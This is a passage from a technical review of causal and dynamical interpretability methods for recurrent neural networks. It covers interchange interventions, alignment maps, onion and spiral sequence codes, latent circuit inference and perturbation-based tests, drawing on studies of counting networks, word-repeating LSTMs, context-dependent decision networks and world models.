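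They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. In small ones the IIA stayed at chance. It rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network offers many accidental effects to choose from. A trained map thus needs a control of its own, such as the same search on an untrained network of the same size. (With no limit on the map at all, there are proofs that nearly any graph can be made to fit.)

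### Counting up and counting down

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied DAS to recurrent networks that count. A network reads 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token. It must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. The network never receives a number as an input or label. The Multi-Object task has three kinds of demonstration token and the Single-Object task has one, both with a separate response token. The Same-Object task uses the same token for demonstration and response.

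They trained five LSTMs and five GRUs on each task to above 99% accuracy. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a gated network like the LSTM, but it carries one vector from step to step instead of two, the hidden state and the cell state. The swaps in the LSTMs used both vectors.

Two programs could solve the task. The Up-Down program has a single Count, which rises by one with each demonstration and falls by one with each response, and a Phase variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared. It stops when Count reaches zero. The Up-Up program has a Demo Count and a Response Count, both of which only rise, and stops when they are equal. For example, suppose the base contains three demonstrations and one response so far, so its Count is 2, and the source contains two and one, so its Count is 1. After the source's Count replaces the base's, the Up-Down program predicts one more response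 instead of two, and then the end token. A swap succeeds only if the network gets every token determined by the program right.

The results for two of the tasks are below. Every number is an IIA.

| Network and task | Alignment map | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Response Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | rotation | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.481 | 0.417 |
| GRU, Multi-Object | linear | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
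| GRU, Same-Object | rotation | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.402 |
| GRU, Same-Object | linear | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | rotation | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | linear | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | rotation | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.801 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | linear | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.970 |

With a rotation, Up-Down scores clearly higher than Up-Up on the Multi-Object networks. The rotation was necessary. In a 20-unit LSTM, two units visibly tracked Count, but swapping both succeeded only 40% of the time, and the errors followed no pattern.

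The Same-Object GRUs fit neither program under a rotation. They scored 0.370 on Count swaps and 0.373 on Phase swaps. Under the sampling that Grant and colleagues describe, two random states share the same Count about 8% of the time and the same Phase about half the time, so the Count score is much better than a swap with no effect would get, while the Phase score is worse. A swap can do worse than having no effect because every swap had to replace at least 16 of the 128 coordinates.

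Grant and colleagues then replaced R with a general invertible linear map, X(h + b), where X is a matrix and b a constant vector. This raised the Same-Object GRU's score for Count from 0.370 to 0.991, because a linear map can separate two variables even when the network stores them along directions that aren't perpendicular, which a rotation can't do. Suppose that a network stores Count c along the direction (1, 0) and Phase p, which is −1 or +1, along (0.6, 0.8). The first coordinate of h is then c + 0.6p. Swapping that coordinate also transfers some of the source's Phase, so the network's Count is off by 1.2 if the phases differ. A linear map can remove this error by subtracting 0.75 times the second coordinate from the first before the swap.

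With linear maps, however, the Up-Up variables also score above 0.9, so the IIA no longer separates the two programs. This makes some sense, since Count is the Demo Count minus the Response Count. A third program, in which the network moves along a fixed interval at a speed set by the number of demonstrations, still reached only 72% on a Multi-Object GRU and 89% on a Same-Object one. Grant and colleagues had proposed this program after plotting the Same-Object GRU's states. During the responses, the states moved along a line in the same direction as during the demonstrations, whereas a network that counted down would have reversed direction. Grant and colleagues therefore claim only that a linear map can recover Count and Phase variables from this network and use them to control its output, not that the network has distinct Count and Phase variables in the way the Multi-Object networks do.

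The score also depends on the size of the subspace. When Grant and colleagues restricted the linear map to one coordinate per variable, the Same-Object GRU's score for Count fell from 0.991 to 0.68.

Average IIA also doesn't show where swaps fail. In a Multi-Object GRU, IIA fell smoothly as the counts grew and as the gap between the base's and the source's counts widened. Large counts were rare in the test because every long sequence also passes through all the small counts as it rises and falls. Under the stated sampling rule, about 60% of the sampled states have a Count of 5 or less, and about 3% have a Count of 16 or more. An explanation that failed on every count above 15 could therefore still score well over 90%.

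### Sequences stored by magnitude

In the counting networks, the causal graph scored well once the linear map was made more flexible. But Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found networks that did not store tokens in separate linear subspaces, as reported in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*.

The GRUs read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them in order. During the repetition, each network received its previous output as input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without error. The natural causal graph has one variable per position, which holds the token at that position until the network outputs it.

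The first hypothesis was that each variable has its own linear subspace in the final state before the output begins. Csordás and colleagues used a variant of DAS that learns the rotation and also assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none, so the subspaces could differ in size. For each test they drew a sequence y and selected each position with probability one half. The base was y with random tokens at the selected positions, and the source was y with random tokens everywhere else. Replacing the base's subspaces for all the selected positions with the source's should make the network output exactly y.

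The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. Storing pairs would help a network that receives its own last output as input, because it can look up the pair that begins with that token and output the second member. Changing one token means swapping two variables, because the token appears in two pairs. These tests therefore changed only one token at a time and used a source sequence with the same neighbouring tokens.

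| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA, one subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| IIA, one subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success of magnitude-based edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two linear hypotheses explain the large networks but fail completely on the smallest ones. The small networks' update gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state, gave a clue to how these networks work. In the 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, which left each token in its own set of units. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed slowly and together, so each token entered the same units more weakly than the one before.

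Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation. A token has the same direction at every position, and its magnitude shows where in the sequence it belongs. In a toy version where each token enters at 0.4 times the strength of the last, the sequence a, b, c becomes

h = 1·e(a) + 0.4·e(b) + 0.16·e(c)

where e(a) is the direction for a. The output layer sees mostly a and produces it. The network then receives a as its next input and subtracts e(a), which leaves b as the strongest token, and so on through the layers. No subspace belongs to the second position, because every direction that carries b's strength also carries that of a and c. The code is also compact: a network needs to tell apart 30 directions, where a linear code for nine positions would need 270.

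To test this account, Csordás and colleagues changed a token by adding a scaled difference to the state:

h_new = h + s(j) ⊙ [e(new) − e(old)]

Here e is a learned vector for each token, ⊙ multiplies unit by unit, and the scale s(j) depends on the position j through an exponential and a linear term. They trained e and s with the GRU frozen. In the 64-unit networks, the edit worked 87% of the time. When they fixed the scaling parameters to remove the exponential decay, it worked only 21% of the time.

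This edit adds to the state instead of swapping in a value from a source run. Csordás and colleagues prove that a swap in onion coordinates amounts to the same addition, so if the addition succeeds, the swap does too. However, the swapped vectors then come from a learned table, not from the source's actual state, so the link to the network's own activity is looser than in DAS. The number of tokens changed can't explain the gap between this edit's score and that of the first linear test. This edit changes one token and the first linear test changed about half the sequence at once, but the test with pairs of tokens also changed one at a time and scored 1% in the 64-unit networks.

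The linear search can work on small networks if they contain linear subspaces to find. Csordás and colleagues trained another set of GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as input, and so could not peel off one layer after another. In those with 64 units, the search found pair subspaces with an IIA of 95%.

The magnitude-based onion edit also succeeds about 95% of the time on the largest networks, even though they have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that gates closing in sequence resemble a gradual decay closely enough for the edit to approximate them. A high score for the onion edit therefore does not prove that a network uses an onion code.

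### What a low score rejects

The first and third tests used the same graph, with one variable per position, each holding one token. On the 64-unit networks, it scored 0% with one alignment map and 87% with another. A researcher who had stopped after the first test might have wrongly concluded that these networks do not store the sequence by position. The Same-Object GRU's rise from 0.370 to 0.991 is a milder example of the same problem.

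An interchange intervention tests the graph and the alignment map together. Low interchange intervention accuracy means that at least one of them is wrong or that the search for a map got stuck, but it can't show which. A failure counts against the graph itself only if it persists across a reasonable range of maps that the researcher specified in advance. Otherwise, the researcher can always blame the map and try a more flexible one.

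### Real words and impossible ones

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion account on English words instead of random tokens. They studied one LSTM that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, spelled out as phonemes (speech sounds). An encoder reads the word and passes its final state to a decoder, which repeats the word. To measure each phoneme's contribution, they subtracted the state before it from the state after it. The contributions shrank from position to position, as the onion account predicts. But the direction of a given phoneme's contribution also changed gradually with position, and its directions at distant positions were nearly at right angles.

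They therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which a phoneme's direction shrinks and rotates with position. They compared it with the onion edit and with DAS as a baseline for separate subspaces. Each edit changed one phoneme and succeeded only if the decoder pronounced exactly the intended word.

| Words before and after the edit | DAS, one position | DAS, two positions | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
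| Real word to made-up word | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| Made-up word to real word | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| Real word to real word | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Momeni and colleagues conclude from the failure of one-position DAS that positions do not occupy separate subspaces. The last row makes that conclusion less secure, although it comes from a single run. With the same network and graph, DAS fails completely on one set of pairs and succeeds more than half the time on another. The DAS sources may also have put the baseline at a disadvantage. Their phonemes were random outside the copied window, so many sources were probably strings that no English speaker would say, and Momeni and colleagues report checking only that the network repeated the bases and targets correctly. The ranking of the methods is the same in every row.

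The case for rotation is stronger. Adding rotation to a steadily decaying scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72. The resulting spiral formula was also more accurate than the onion formula (0.65), despite having fewer parameters. But adding rotation to the onion formula, which already has a linear drift, lowered its accuracy to 0.62. These results come from a single network. The onion code appeared as the only solution in small networks but not in large ones, so a larger LSTM might store words differently.

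### Choosing the time step

In a feed-forward network, the researcher must choose a layer for the swap. Geiger and colleagues found that the same two equality variables scored 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second, and 50%, or chance, in the third. In a recurrent network, the researcher must instead choose two time steps, one in the base and one in the source, because their lengths can differ.

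Csordás and Momeni and their colleagues always edited the state at the end of the input. This tests how the network stores a finished sequence and reads it out, but not how it adds a token to the store. Grant and colleagues chose the step to copy from and the step to copy into independently, from all the demonstration and response tokens. They might use the same map to replace the Count at the tenth response in one run with the Count from the fifth demonstration in another. Success under those conditions is strong evidence for a single number that the network uses throughout the task.

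They left out the steps with the trigger token. In one of their plots, for a 20-unit LSTM, the coordinate aligned with Count rose by one more at the trigger and fell by two at the first response, so at the trigger its value was one higher than the program's. A Count taken from that step and placed in the middle of the responses would probably have produced one response too many. The graph needs only a small correction at the trigger, but testing only swaps at that step, with sources from other steps, could have made it look entirely wrong.

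Because F is repeated, all time steps should share one alignment map, which may fit less well than separate maps. Results from the word-repeating LSTM give a rough idea of how much accuracy a shared rule loses. The additive edit succeeded 77% of the time with a freely fitted vector for each position, 73% with the spiral formula, which derives every position's vector from the same few parameters per unit, and 65% with the onion formula. Unlike a table of separate vectors, the spiral formula also predicts how to edit positions it wasn't fitted on.

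Recurrence also makes swapping the whole of h useless as a test. The rest of a run depends only on h and the inputs still to come, so after the swap the base continues as the source would with those inputs, whatever the network computes. Transformers behave differently because they can look back at earlier tokens. When Grant and colleagues replaced the entire first-layer state at the latest position in two-layer transformers, the output continued as if no swap had been made in 96% of cases. For an LSTM, the whole of h has to include the cell state. In the word-repeating network, edits to the cell state alone succeeded 89% of the time, while edits to the other vector alone never did.

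### States that never occur naturally

A swap can produce a combination of values that no input would create. In the Up-Up program, the Response Count can't exceed the Demo Count, but a swap could put a Response Count of 7 into a run with three demonstrations. The program has no sensible prediction for that state, and the network wasn't trained on it. Grant and colleagues removed pairs that would produce such states. The flip-flop doesn't have this problem at the level of the graph, because all eight combinations of its memories occur in ordinary runs.

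Even when the graph allows a combination, the corresponding state may never have occurred in training. In the word-repeating LSTM, spiral edits that produced made-up words succeeded 72% of the time when any phoneme could replace any other, 77% when the result contained only phoneme pairs found in the training words, and 87% when it contained only triples found there. Momeni and colleagues take this to mean that the statistics of English shape the positional code. A simpler explanation is that the edit works equally well in all cases, but the decoder handles states unlike those it was trained on poorly. However, the unedited network repeated all of these made-up words correctly, so the decoder can handle the states that the encoder itself produces for them. The edited states must differ from those in some way that matters more for unfamiliar words.

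In a recurrent network, such a difference may fade, persist or grow after the swap, depending on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. Near a saddle, it can push the network into the wrong memory. The same imperfect swap can pass the test if the network stores the graph's variable in well-separated stable states, but fail if it stores the variable along a line attractor, where nothing pulls the state back to the right value.

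## How well does each explanation predict what a perturbation does?

Both kinds of explanation imply something about how a network would behave if someone changed it, so the same experiment can test both. The experimenter alters the network's activity or weights, makes the corresponding change in the explanation, runs the altered network and the altered explanation on the same inputs, and compares the resulting states or outputs. One kind of perturbation, an interchange intervention, replaces activity in the network with activity from another run. Other perturbations push the activity in an arbitrary direction, silence a unit or weaken a connection.

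### Translating a change

A change in activity is usually simple to translate. Suppose an experimenter lowers h from 0.96 to −0.24 in the one-unit flip-flop network. The alignment map translates this as do(M = −1), while the dynamical explanation can use the altered state as it is. Both explanations correctly predict that the stored value will flip. The dynamical explanation also predicts roughly how long the flip will take, because small displacements from the boundary at 0 double at each step. The actual states are −0.24, −0.45, −0.72 and −0.89.

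The effect of a change in weights is harder to predict. If the experimenter lowers the recurrent weight from 2 to 0.9, the only fixed point in silence is 0, and a stored +1 fades to about 0.06 within 20 steps. The graph has no variable for the weight, so it makes no prediction. The fixed points at ±0.96 belong to the old F. A first-order estimate of how they move with the weight puts them at ±0.85, when in fact they have disappeared. Searching for the fixed points of the altered network gives the right answer, but that answer comes from the altered network and not from the explanation.

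A score should cover only the effect of the perturbation, which is the difference between the perturbed run and an unperturbed run with the same inputs and noise. Otherwise an explanation gets credit for the parts of the run that the perturbation didn't touch. One suitable measure is

effect skill = 1 − Σ ||actual effect − predicted effect||² / Σ ||actual effect||²

where a forecast of no effect scores 0. For discrete outputs, the equivalent baseline is the share of perturbations that leave the output unchanged.

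The choice of perturbations also matters. An experimenter can change a variable or connection in the explanation and make the matching change in the network, but this tests only changes that the explanation can represent. Random perturbations of the network also include changes that the alignment map translates as no change in the explanation. The explanation then predicts no relevant effect, which can be easy to refute.

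### Weight changes in a latent circuit

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) developed an explanation that does have terms for connections. They trained a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units on context-dependent decisions. A cue at the start of each trial indicates whether colour or motion is relevant, and after a delay the network receives evidence about both. Leftward motion and green count towards a left choice, and rightward motion and red count towards a right choice. The network must choose using only the relevant feature.

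Their explanation is a latent circuit, a small recurrent network with eight nodes: two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Since each node is a named variable with a rule for its next value, the circuit is both a causal graph with continuous variables and a dynamical system. If v is the vector of node activities, the network and the circuit (leaving out noise) follow

h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α [W h(t) + W_in x(t)]₊
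v(t+1) = (1 − α) v(t) + α [w v(t) + w_in x(t)]₊

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and α = 0.2. W is the network's 50-by-50 matrix of recurrent weights and w the circuit's 8-by-8 matrix. A matrix Q with eight perpendicular columns of length 1 links the two levels:

h ≈ Q v

Column q_i is the pattern of network activity that corresponds to node i. The fitting procedure adjusts Q, w and the circuit's input and output weights until Qv matches the recorded activity and the circuit performs the task, without ever using W. The circuit runs on its own predictions, so the fit tests rollouts. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in the hidden states on test trials. The first eight principal components capture 97.9% without modeling any dynamics, so an eight-node circuit could not have done much better.

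In the fitted circuit, each sensory node excites the choice node it supports, and each context node inhibits the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. On motion trials, the context signal should therefore suppress colour before it can affect the choice.

To check this against W, Langdon and Engel worked out how W and w should be related. If h = Qv holds exactly, substituting it into the first equation and multiplying by Qᵀ gives

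Qᵀ [W Q v + W_in x]₊ = [w v + w_in x]₊

Wherever all the sums inside the brackets are positive, the brackets have no effect. If the equation holds throughout a region of such states and inputs, the terms in v must match:

Qᵀ W Q = w

In practice this is only approximate, because the fit isn't perfect and, as Langdon and Engel acknowledge, the network's states and inputs are low-dimensional and so probably don't fill such a region. Still, the connectivity they extracted from the network had a correlation of 0.89 with the circuit's connectivity. This is good evidence for the circuit, since the fitting procedure used only activity.

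The relation also translates a change in one latent connection into a change in the network. To strengthen the connection from node j to node i by ε, the experimenter adds ε q_i q_jᵀ to W. Because the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1,

Qᵀ (W + ε q_i q_jᵀ) Q = QᵀWQ + a matrix with ε in row i, column j and zeros elsewhere

The added matrix has rank one. It multiplies the activity along q_j by ε and adds the result along q_i. It may alter all 2,500 weights slightly, but it corresponds to a single connection in the circuit.

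Langdon and Engel tested two such changes. First, they weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. The circuit predicted that colour would start to influence choices on motion trials, and in the network it did. Then they weakened the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node. The circuit predicted fewer right choices on colour trials, and the network made fewer. They judged the match by comparing how choices varied with motion and colour evidence, so the result is qualitative.

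Langdon and Engel argue that these tests are needed because a model can fit the data well without capturing the mechanism behind them. One of their controls shows that correct behaviour alone reveals little about that mechanism. They shuffled the network's responses among trial conditions while keeping each trial's inputs and outputs, and fitted new circuits. These circuits still performed the task accurately, but their connections varied more than those of circuits fitted to the real responses, which constrained the connections much better. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks and fitted 100 circuits to each. Among the ten best circuits for one network, the connections had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the best circuit. The networks fell into three groups with different connection strengths, though all used suppression.

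Earlier work had explained the same task dynamically, by linearizing similar networks and describing a selection vector, a direction at each fixed point that determines which inputs the network accumulates. That explanation seemed to need no suppression. Langdon and Engel found the selection vector in their networks too, and interpret it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. In their view, a dynamical mechanism can predict the effects of changes to the state or the inputs, but only a circuit can predict how changes to the connections will alter the dynamics. The one-unit flip-flop with its weakened recurrent weight is a simple case of this.

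### Activity that carries information but has no effect

Methods based only on correlations had suggested that irrelevant evidence is barely suppressed in this task. Langdon and Engel reproduced that result by training a linear decoder to estimate the motion evidence from their network's activity. The motion signal was as strong on colour trials as on motion trials along the decoder's direction, but it was suppressed on colour trials along the direction of the circuit's motion nodes.

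They then pushed the network's activity along each direction by the same amount. Pushing along the circuit's motion direction shifted choices towards the right on motion trials, while pushing along the decoder's direction had little effect. The irrelevant motion signal exists in the network but doesn't drive the choice. A decoder finds whatever direction best predicts the evidence, whether or not the network uses it.

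*Latent computing by biological neural networks*, by Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), provides equations that make this distinction easy to see. In the simplest case, the network's weight matrix has rank one, W = (1/N) m nᵀ, and the network has a single latent variable

κ(t) = (1/N) Σ n_i h_i(t)

In update form, and leaving out a constant bias, unit i follows

h_i(t+1) = (1 − α) h_i(t) + α tanh(m_i κ(t) + input)

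So m_i determines how strongly κ drives unit i, and n_i determines how much unit i contributes to κ. The units influence one another only through κ. Pushing a unit with a large n_i, a coding unit, therefore changes the later activity of the whole network. Pushing a unit with n_i = 0, a redundant unit, changes nothing except that unit, and the push fades by a factor of 1 − α per step. (If the readout uses that unit directly, the output may change briefly.)

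Two units with the same m_i and the same inputs have the same activity in ordinary runs, even if one is coding and the other redundant. No analysis of that activity can tell them apart, but pushing each unit once can. The explanation's predictions for redundant units matter as much as those for coding units, because an explanation that predicted an effect from every push would be wrong about the redundant ones.

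Dinc and colleagues also examined a change of input in a rank-two network that had learned the two-bit flip-flop. The network had four stable states, one for each combination of the two stored bits, and a constant input to the first line eliminated two of them. The causal graph also predicts this, because a constant input keeps overwriting the first bit and leaves only the second free to vary.

Langdon and Engel could not perturb the brain in the same way. They fitted latent circuits to existing recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys performing the context task, and again found suppression. The circuits explained 88% and 76% of the variance in the responses projected onto Q, but this projection captured only 11% and 7% of the total variance. When they fitted the model without recurrent connections, they got different subspaces from the same data, with less suppression. To decide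 which subspaces mattered, they looked at error trials in which motion and colour pointed to opposite choices. As expected from the circuit, the irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on those trials. This supports the circuit, but errors are not controlled perturbations, so something else that differed on those trials could have affected both the suppression and the choice.

### Twins that respond differently

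Both of Langdon and Engel's weight changes corresponded to connections in their circuit. In *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, a 2025 abstract for the neuroscience conference COSYNE, Zhang and a co-author also tested perturbation patterns that need not correspond to anything in a circuit. They trained a 200-unit network on a delayed decision task and used it as the ground truth. They then trained twin networks of the same size to reproduce its behaviour and the activity of each of its units.

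Under normal conditions, the twins' trajectories matched the original's almost perfectly, but their connections differed substantially. The same patterned perturbation made the trajectories of the original and a twin diverge drastically. Latent circuits fitted to the networks showed that they all shared the same low-rank connectivity, and perturbations aligned with it had highly consistent effects. The abstract doesn't quantify the divergence, and no full paper seems to have followed yet.

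The result makes mathematical sense because different weight matrices can produce the same activity. If the activity always stays in the subspace spanned by the columns of Q, and A is any matrix with AQ = 0, then W and W + A produce exactly the same runs, because A maps every state in that subspace to zero. For example, if the activity of a 200-unit network has eight dimensions, it determines only eight independent combinations of each unit's 200 incoming weights and leaves the other 192 free. Both networks also have the same latent connectivity, since Qᵀ(W + A)Q = QᵀWQ. They can therefore respond identically to every perturbation that keeps the activity in the subspace, but differently to one that moves it outside.

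The flip-flop network can have a twin too. Add a second unit that receives no input, so that it always returns to 0, and let b be the weight from it to the first unit:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t) + b h₂(t) + 3x(t))
h₂(t+1) = 0

Let b be 0 in the original and −5 in the twin. In ordinary runs h₂ is always 0, so the two networks behave identically. They also have the same fixed points, and their Jacobians have the same eigenvalues. But if an experimenter sets h₂ to 0.5 while both networks store +1, the original keeps its memory and the twin switches to −1. The twin's linearized model includes the connection, but it predicts only that h₁ will dip from 0.96 to 0.75 and then recover.

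An explanation based only on activity has no evidence about directions the activity never takes. A researcher who has the trained network can do better with a fixed-point analysis, because the Jacobian is computed from F and covers all directions around the fixed point. But a list of fixed points and eigenvalues would not have shown the difference between these twins.

Connections outside the main subspace can also matter when the network isn't perturbed. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studied networks that had to estimate a location. A low-rank core produced most of the task-related dynamics, and fixing the activity along those few dimensions confirmed their causal role. But accurate localization and robustness to inputs with new statistics depended on additional connections that a low-rank approximation would discard.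 Langdon and Engel, however, report that their latent circuit predicted the network's behaviour on inputs outside the range used for fitting, so how well a low-rank explanation handles new inputs may depend on the task.

The same problem arises for networks fitted to brain recordings, where the wiring is less certain. One remedy is to build in known anatomy. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested such additions against experiments in which light switched off parts of the cortex. Some biological features improved the predictions, such as confining inhibitory neurons' connections to their own brain area, but others made no significant difference or made the predictions worse.

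### Silencing neurons and following the dynamics

Some researchers use perturbations to connect the causal and dynamical accounts of one network. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to imitate a hidden Markov model, a system that jumps at random between a few hidden states. Such a model is already a small causal graph, because the current hidden state determines the probabilities of the next state and of the output. The networks received only random noise as input and had to produce outputs that matched the model's statistics.

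Without noise, every network settled at a single fixed point, although the obvious dynamical guess is one stable fixed point per hidden state. With noise, the activity circled along a closed orbit. It moved slowly through some regions, each with its own output probabilities, and quickly between them. A map of fixed points would have predicted no switching, and Torre and colleagues say that the usual linearization around fixed points offers limited insight here. They instead computed Jacobians at many locations along the orbit and found that a few unstable directions appeared just before each transition.

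Torre and colleagues traced the transitions in the network for two hidden states to two groups of three "kick neurons", with one group for each direction of switching. Two larger populations, of about 70 neurons in total, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons. Torre and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the kick neurons, or the noise reaching them through these populations, by a factor μ. They compared perturbed and normal runs of 60 steps with the same starting states and noise.

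With μ = 0, the activity stayed in its current slow region, and the Jacobian lost its critical eigenvalue pairs. These are pairs of complex eigenvalues near the boundary between decay and growth, and they accompany the circling motion. With μ = 2, the activity overshot the region it was moving towards, and the number of critical pairs did not change. Equivalent manipulations of neurons outside the accumulating populations did not disrupt the switching.

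The control manipulation is the best evidence that these particular neurons cause the transitions. The loss of eigenvalues is only partly independent evidence, because silencing a neuron also removes its influence from the Jacobian. It does show that the intervention stopped the circling motion rather than just hiding the switches from the output.

The hidden Markov model predicts only some of these effects. Silencing the kick neurons for one direction corresponds to setting one transition probability to zero, which correctly predicts that the system stays where it is. Doubling their activity has no counterpart in the model. A higher transition probability would mean more frequent switches, but the main effect in the network was an overshoot, and the graph has no variable for how far the activity travels.

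Torre and colleagues changed the neurons for the whole run, which cannot show when a neuron matters. A 2025 workshop paper, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, restricts each intervention to a short window of time steps. It also computes the Jacobian at the states that the network actually visits, J(t) = ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t). To first order, a small displacement d at step t becomes

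J(t+k−1) … J(t+1) J(t) d

after k steps. The windowed interventions identify the neurons that the task depends on, and the Jacobians describe how they influence one another at that moment.

One test used a context-dependent flip-flop in a network whose units were each either excitatory or inhibitory. The method found separate circuits for holding a memory, switching it and applying the context. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuit, while inhibitory neurons contributed when the memory switched. When the context changed, the memory circuit remained stable and the context circuit reorganized. An analysis that averaged over the whole run would have missed this division. The division resembles the causal graph for the flip-flop, where one part of the rule for M keeps the old value and the other overwrites it.

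*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the same approach to more tasks. On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the approach recovered the right circuits with high precision and selected neurons more robustly than a method based on correlations. The paper also found that VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neurons, were involved in processing unexpected stimuli in anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset.

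If silencing ten neurons impairs the memory, those neurons contribute to it. To test an explanation, the researcher must also use it to predict the effect of a change that wasn't used to find the circuit, such as halving the neurons' activity or silencing them during a different window. The product of Jacobians can predict the effects of small changes, but complete silencing may be too large for a first-order approximation.

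### One edit and twelve steps

A strict test for a recurrent network is to change the hidden state once and then let F run without further intervention. Liu and Chen (2026) did this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a world model, which is a network that predicts how an environment will develop. Theirs had a 192-dimensional hidden state and predicted the motion of two discs that could collide. They tested the essentially causal explanation that something in the hidden state acts as a disc's velocity, so changing it should alter the predicted motion as a real change in velocity would. The simulator that had produced the training data also supplied the correct prediction.

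Liu and Chen constructed the edit by running the network on 1,024 pairs of cases that differed only in one velocity component of one disc at one moment, then subtracting the two hidden states in each pair. They used the main directions of these differences as a subspace, and used a regression to estimate how far to move along each direction, given the actual positions and velocities and the desired change. At test time, they added this edit to the hidden state once, and the network predicted the next 12 steps without new observations.

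They tested subspaces of different sizes on three trained networks and chose the smallest that passed on at least two, which had four dimensions. They then repeated the same procedure, unchanged, on three new networks, scoring cases with and without collisions separately. Two of the three passed both tests. In the third, only 71% of the cases without collisions met all the criteria, too few to pass. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits to the wrong disc did not reproduce the intended effect. An edit fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 in two of the three networks.

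A four-dimensional edit is enough to start the right future, but the dynamics contradict the idea that the network has a four-dimensional model of velocity. Liu and Chen fitted local linear models to the changes in hidden state from one step to the next. Only about 2 to 3% of the edit's measured influence stayed within the four dimensions after one step, and the rest spread to the other 188. In an ideal latent circuit, activity that starts in the subspace remains there. The four dimensions are therefore not enough to predict the future, and they would fail as a dynamical explanation of the network. The result may depend on training, since these networks had seen examples with edited velocities.

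A similar test with positions shows why baselines matter. Liu and Chen shifted a disc's position by a small amount and made the corresponding edit in three networks. The edit met the basic rollout criterion in all three at every size they tried, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. The criterion was therefore too lenient to detect whether the edit had worked. The edits failed the stricter test, which compared them with edits to the wrong disc.

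### Reconstruction and rollout under stimulation

When the true network is unknown, as in brain recordings, the researcher must learn the explanation and the translation of perturbations from the same data. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) address this in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*. A state-space model describes recordings through a few latent variables, s, with a rule g for their next values and a function that translates them into neural activity. In the interventional version,

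s(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(s(t)) + B u(t) + noise

where u(t) is the stimulation and B determines which latent variables it reaches. The mask m(t) is 0 for those variables and 1 for the rest. Stimulation therefore replaces a variable's normal rule with a value set from outside (plus noise), much like the do() of a causal graph.

These interventions help identify the latent variables. Without them, one could rotate the latent variables, adjust the mapping to neural activity to compensate, and get the same recordings. Stimulation breaks this symmetry because it disconnects particular variables from their past. Tolle and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the latent variables are unique except for their order, scale and offset if, for every pair of variables, some stimulation affects one and not the other.

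They report three scores, all of them correlations between predicted and true values on test trials:

- For reconstruction accuracy, the model uses the full recording to infer the latent variables and then reproduces that same recording.
- For rollout accuracy, it infers only the starting state and predicts the rest, given the stimulation.
- Latent accuracy compares the predicted latent variables with the true ones, which is possible only in simulations.

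In a simulated system with two stable states, like the flip-flop, latent accuracy rose from near chance with no interventions to near its maximum with about 600 interventions. Varying the strength of the stimulation helped more than varying its timing. Reconstruction accuracy stayed close to its maximum even when the model had failed to recover the latent dynamics, because the model could infer each state from the recording it had to reproduce. Rollout accuracy followed latent accuracy closely, so it is more informative than reconstruction accuracy when the true latent variables are unknown.

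Interventions don't help if the model cannot represent the right dynamics. Tolle and colleagues simulated three theories of decision-making that can produce indistinguishable activity in ordinary trials. The first has a single stable point, the second has a line attractor and the third has two stable states. When trained on data with interventions, a version of their model with a linear rule g recovered the first two systems but merged the two stable states of the third into one. A nonlinear version recovered all three.

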